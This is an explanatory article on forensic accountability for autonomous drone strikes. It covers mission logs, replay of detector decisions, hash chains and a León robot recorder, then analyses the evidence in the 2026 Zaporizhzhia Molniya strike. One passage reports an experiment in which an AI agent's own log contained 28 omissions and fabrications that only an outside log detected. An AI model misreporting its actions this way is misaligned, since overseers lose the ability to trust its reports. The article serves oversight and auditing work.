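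Most of the evidence about who was responsible for a strike is outside the drone. If poor light caused the mistake, the company's managers may be at fault for hiding their test results, or the colonel for ignoring a warning about dusk. The drone's log would be identical in both cases, so investigators would need the company's test reports, the manual and the colonel's messages.

### What an investigator needs

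An investigator would want at least six kinds of record from the mission:

- **Sensor data.** These should include frames in which the detector found nothing, because a missed bus may leave no other trace.
- **The model version.** An update after the strike may have removed the fault.
- **Confidence scores.** The log should also contain the thresholds and the scores that fell below them.
- **Mission limits.** These are the permitted area, time, types of target and number of attacks, with any changes made during the flight.
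- **Messages between robots.** Each needs a time of sending and a time of arrival. Without these, nobody could discover that one of the three drones at the bridge had relied on a position 40 seconds old.
- **Human approvals.** Each should come with a copy of what the screen showed and for how long.

An entry such as "approved, 19:41:55" shows only that someone pressed a button at that time. With a copy of the screen, investigators can judge whether a careful operator would have noticed the minibus's windows.

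Some recent designs for software agents record this kind of detail. *KYA* (2026) describes a log that stores the instructions an agent received, its responses, the exact commands it tried to run, the messages agents used to delegate work to one another, and human approvals. *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support* (Rousek, 2026) proposes a similar approach for defence intelligence analysts. Separate software roles plan the work, gather evidence, check claims, write a draft and review it. An analyst must approve the scope at the start and the release of the final brief.

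In Rousek's example, the system must find out whether a country is moving towards a rival bloc. The checking role marks a minister's public statement as supported, but a formal change of policy as contested because no policy document is available. The system stores both labels in a table, so a reviewer can later check whether the final brief overstated the evidence.

The approval record in this design contains the approval point, the time and the analyst's name. The system stores the drafts separately, with version numbers. A reviewer would have to match the two to find out what the analyst approved. Rousek argues that nobody can reliably reconstruct such records later if the system did not capture them while running. The framework is untested, and it doesn't solve the problem of an enemy planting false evidence for the software to find.

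The law offers little detail that rules for military records could copy. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about a system or who must write them.

### Replaying the decision

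Investigators can replay a decision if they have the sensor data and the right model. They feed the recorded frame to the same version of the detector and check whether it returns "military truck, 0.83" again. If it doesn't, they may have the wrong version, or the software may have made a random choice that they haven't reproduced. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing harm by teams of autonomous agents, therefore records both a fingerprint of the model and the seed, which is the number that determines a program's random choices.

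Next, the investigators change one feature of the frame at a time and run the detector again. The results might look like this:

| Input | Score for "military truck" |
|---|---|
| Recorded frame | 0.83 |
| Luggage removed from the roof | 0.81 |
| Different background | 0.82 |
| Brighter image | 0.35 |

These numbers would suggest that the poor light was the cause. A trace-based explanation would have gone back only as far as the report "military truck", while replay also tests the detector that produced that report.

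A brightened picture still differs from one taken at noon, however, and the editing may cause new detection errors. Investigators should therefore also test the detector on real pictures of minibuses taken at different times of day. Replay is less informative when a changed input would have altered the drone's course. If the brighter image had made the drone turn away, its camera would have recorded a different scene from then on, which only a simulator could supply.

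### How a hash chain reveals changes

Replay is worth little if someone has edited the log. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash function, H, which turns any record into a short string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same string. With a good hash function, even a small edit gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct another record that matches the original string. A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

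h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

A toy version shows the effect. Let H multiply the previous hash by 17, add the number in the record and keep the last three digits. The starting hash is 500. Suppose someone later changes the operator's decision time from 12 seconds to 40 to make the approval look more careful.

| Record | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
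| 1. Detector's score, in % | 83 | 583 | 83 | 583 |
| 2. Seconds taken to approve | 12 | 923 | 40 | 951 |
| 3. Metres to nearest building | 140 | 831 | 140 | 307 |

Nobody altered record 3, but its hash changes from 831 to 307 because it depends on record 2's hash. An investigator who had received the original hash, 831, on the day of the strike would know that the log had changed. With all three original hashes, the investigator could also see that the first change was in record 2.

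A forger could defeat this toy function by also changing the distance to 664 metres, which brings the last hash back to 831. With real functions such as SHA-256, finding such a change is infeasible. Two different entries can also produce the same hash if they are encoded as the same text, so KYA's software marks the type of each value before hashing it.

An army that holds the whole log can change the 12 and recalculate every later hash, even if the hash function is perfect. Someone outside the army therefore has to hold a copy of the final hash. A court or a neutral state could do this, or the copy could be stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check so that no single owner can rewrite it.

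A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For a drone, the outside log might come from another unit's radar or a separate recorder wired to the bomb release.

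Proving a violation is easier than ruling one out. If a genuine entry shows an attack outside the permitted area, and investigators have the complete list of permissions, they can conclude that the drone exceeded its limits. But genuine entries from inside the area, however many there are, cannot prove that the drone never attacked anywhere else.

Robots in a team can check one another's records to some extent. AUDITA builds on an older system, PeerReview, in which every computer signs its messages and others audit the logs. If an audit detects a fault, the signatures link it to the computer responsible, and a computer that behaved correctly can disprove a false accusation. At the bridge, drone A's signed messages could show that it had reported its position on time. But all three drones belong to the same army, which could control every signing key.

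### The León architecture

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra et al., 2024) describes a system that combines a hash chain with explanations from a language model. Its recorder, built at the University of León in Spain, stores a robot's map, position, planned path, speed commands, laser readings and camera images. It chains the hashes of selected messages and writes them to Ethereum, a public blockchain. Anyone can check whether and when a hash was added, but only the owner can add one.

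The researchers simulated both the robot, a commercial mobile model called the RB-1, and the Ethereum network. The robot had to visit three points in a virtual hospital. In one version its path was clear, in another an obstacle forced a detour, and in the last a blocked door also made it give up one destination. The researchers compared five hashing schedules with an unprotected recording over 108 runs.

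| Messages hashed | Messages lost, compared with an unprotected recording |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 5% |
| 1 in 50 | Under 10% |
| A different share for each type of message | Under 10% |
| 1 in 10 | Could exceed 30% for types sent about 100 times a second or more |

Hashing one message in 25 produced results between these. Processor and memory load hardly changed, so Fernández-Becerra and colleagues conclude that the system protects data without compromising performance. But the recorder lost more messages as it protected more of them, and every lost message leaves a gap in a later replay.

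The setting with the lowest overhead also leaves 99 of every 100 messages out of the chain. The camera produced about 26 images a second, so only one image roughly every four seconds had a hash. The log of the robot's decision steps had about 2.7 entries a second, so only one entry every 36 seconds had a hash. Someone could edit the messages in between without changing any hash. A better design might chain every message on the robot and send only every hundredth hash to the blockchain. This would still take computing time, especially for camera images of about a megabyte each.

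To produce explanations, a program filters the recording and turns it into readable text. For example, it compares changes in the planned path with the laser readings to infer that an obstacle caused a detour. When someone asks a question, a search step finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and the language model Llama 2 uses them to write an answer. The researchers asked 16 questions six times in each of three scenarios and had GPT-4 compare the 288 answers with the correct ones. They report that at least 75% were right in every scenario.

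The system explained well why the robot had changed its route. It did worse when the robot had to give up a destination, and sometimes failed to detect that the goal had been cancelled. It also often gave the wrong starting position. An accident inquiry would need these details. The system used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and a current model would very probably misread fewer passages, but the researchers suspect that the search sometimes retrieved the wrong passages.

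Seventeen people also rated 48 of the answers, mostly favourably. The paper presents a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 as evidence of strong agreement. This statistic measures whether a person's scores for qualities such as completeness and usefulness rise and fall together, not whether the answers are true. The raters disagreed most on broad questions and on factually inaccurate answers.

The blockchain protects the robot's messages, but the language model can still misread a genuine message. An investigator could use the model's answers to find the relevant part of a long recording, and should then read the original entries.

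### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The main public account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

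| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Found in wreckage, according to officials | No antennas; an Nvidia computer; unencrypted terrain images; code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise |
| Inferred by investigators | People sent the drone to this petrol station; its software chose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks |
| Not publicly established | What the software had detected before the crash; whether the camera showed the victims; what the operators knew about the drone's reliability |

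Only part of the first row has been independently confirmed. The Times photographed computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orin modules. However, Meduza's summary of the Times article, *NYT* (2026), points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kramer cites officials who read the data on the module from "the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the modules were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The public has to rely on what officials told reporters about the fatal drone's computer.

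The evidence that no person was steering the drone is fairly strong. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either, so the radio silence alone doesn't prove that AI chose the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile. The recognition code is better evidence than the module, because a drone that only followed coordinates would have no use for it.

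The code shows which objects the drone could recognise, but it doesn't record what the drone detected that day. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station. It may already have selected a propane tank, as Kramer's sources believe, or it may still have been navigating by the terrain images. In that case, a navigation error killed three people before the software had selected anything. A log of the drone's last detections could show which happened, but the published accounts describe only terrain images and code.

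Some retellings omit these distinctions. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. The headline of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also presents the inference as fact. Meduza and The Insider agree with Kramer on the main points, but both relay the same report, so they don't corroborate it.

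Kramer's sources describe the drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, speaks of machines "making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that learned to track certain objects in virtual reality. Both descriptions could fit the same code, but Kushnikov's draws more attention to the people who prepared the drone.

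Responsibility for a strike may depend little on the AI. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed at pumps and propane tanks in its tests of autonomous drones. If people sent the drone to a petrol station that served no military purpose, they directed an attack at a civilian object, regardless of which tank the software would have picked. Investigators would then need to know who gave the order and what that person knew about the station.

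Evidence of who launched this drone is much harder to get. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports a preliminary Ukrainian assessment that Russia's 50th Varyag brigade is the main operator of the AI version of the Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon. The assessment identifies units that use the weapon but does not identify the crew that launched this one.

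### When the evidence is destroyed or out of reach

Attack drones usually destroy themselves along with their logs. Euromaidan Press reports that a Molniya shot down in July had a separate explosive circuit that would go off when someone opened its top cover. Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did partly because some drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer. Russia could encrypt the next version, and investigators might then learn little more from the wreckage than the make of the parts.

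An army can reduce this loss by keeping copies of the model, the mission limits, the test reports and the launch order on the ground. These all exist before take-off and contain much of the evidence about what people decided, but they can't show what the camera captured later.

Jamming prevents a drone from sending its full log, but a few moments of weak connection would be enough to send a hash of it. At 10 kilobits per second, a 256-bit hash takes less than 0.03 seconds to send. If the drone returns with the log, the hash would make later edits detectable; otherwise, it would prove little more than that a record once existed. The AI Molniya could not send a hash because it has no antenna.

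Armies also have good reason to keep records secret, since a log with images and thresholds can help an enemy build decoys. As a compromise, a state could deposit only hashes of the records with an outside body, and later open the records to investigators who have agreed to keep them secret. But if the state refuses to open them, the outside body can show only that the state is withholding something. Short, predictable entries need a random number added before hashing, or an outsider could hash likely entries until one matches. The León system starts its chain with 32 random bytes partly for privacy.

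The hardest problem is that the party under investigation often holds the evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's cloud logs, which are protected against tampering only if Amazon can be trusted. That assumption fails when whoever runs the logs is a party to the dispute, as an army is when it investigates its own strike. After the Kabul strike, the US military had the drone's video, but reporters found the footage of the water containers.

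In Zaporizhzhia, Russia has the orders, Ukraine has the wreckage, and both have an interest in the outcome. Ukraine could make its evidence more convincing by letting a neutral laboratory copy the computer's memory and publish a hash of the copy, so that other experts could verify they were examining the same data. They would still have to trust Ukraine's account of who handled the computer between the crash and the copying.
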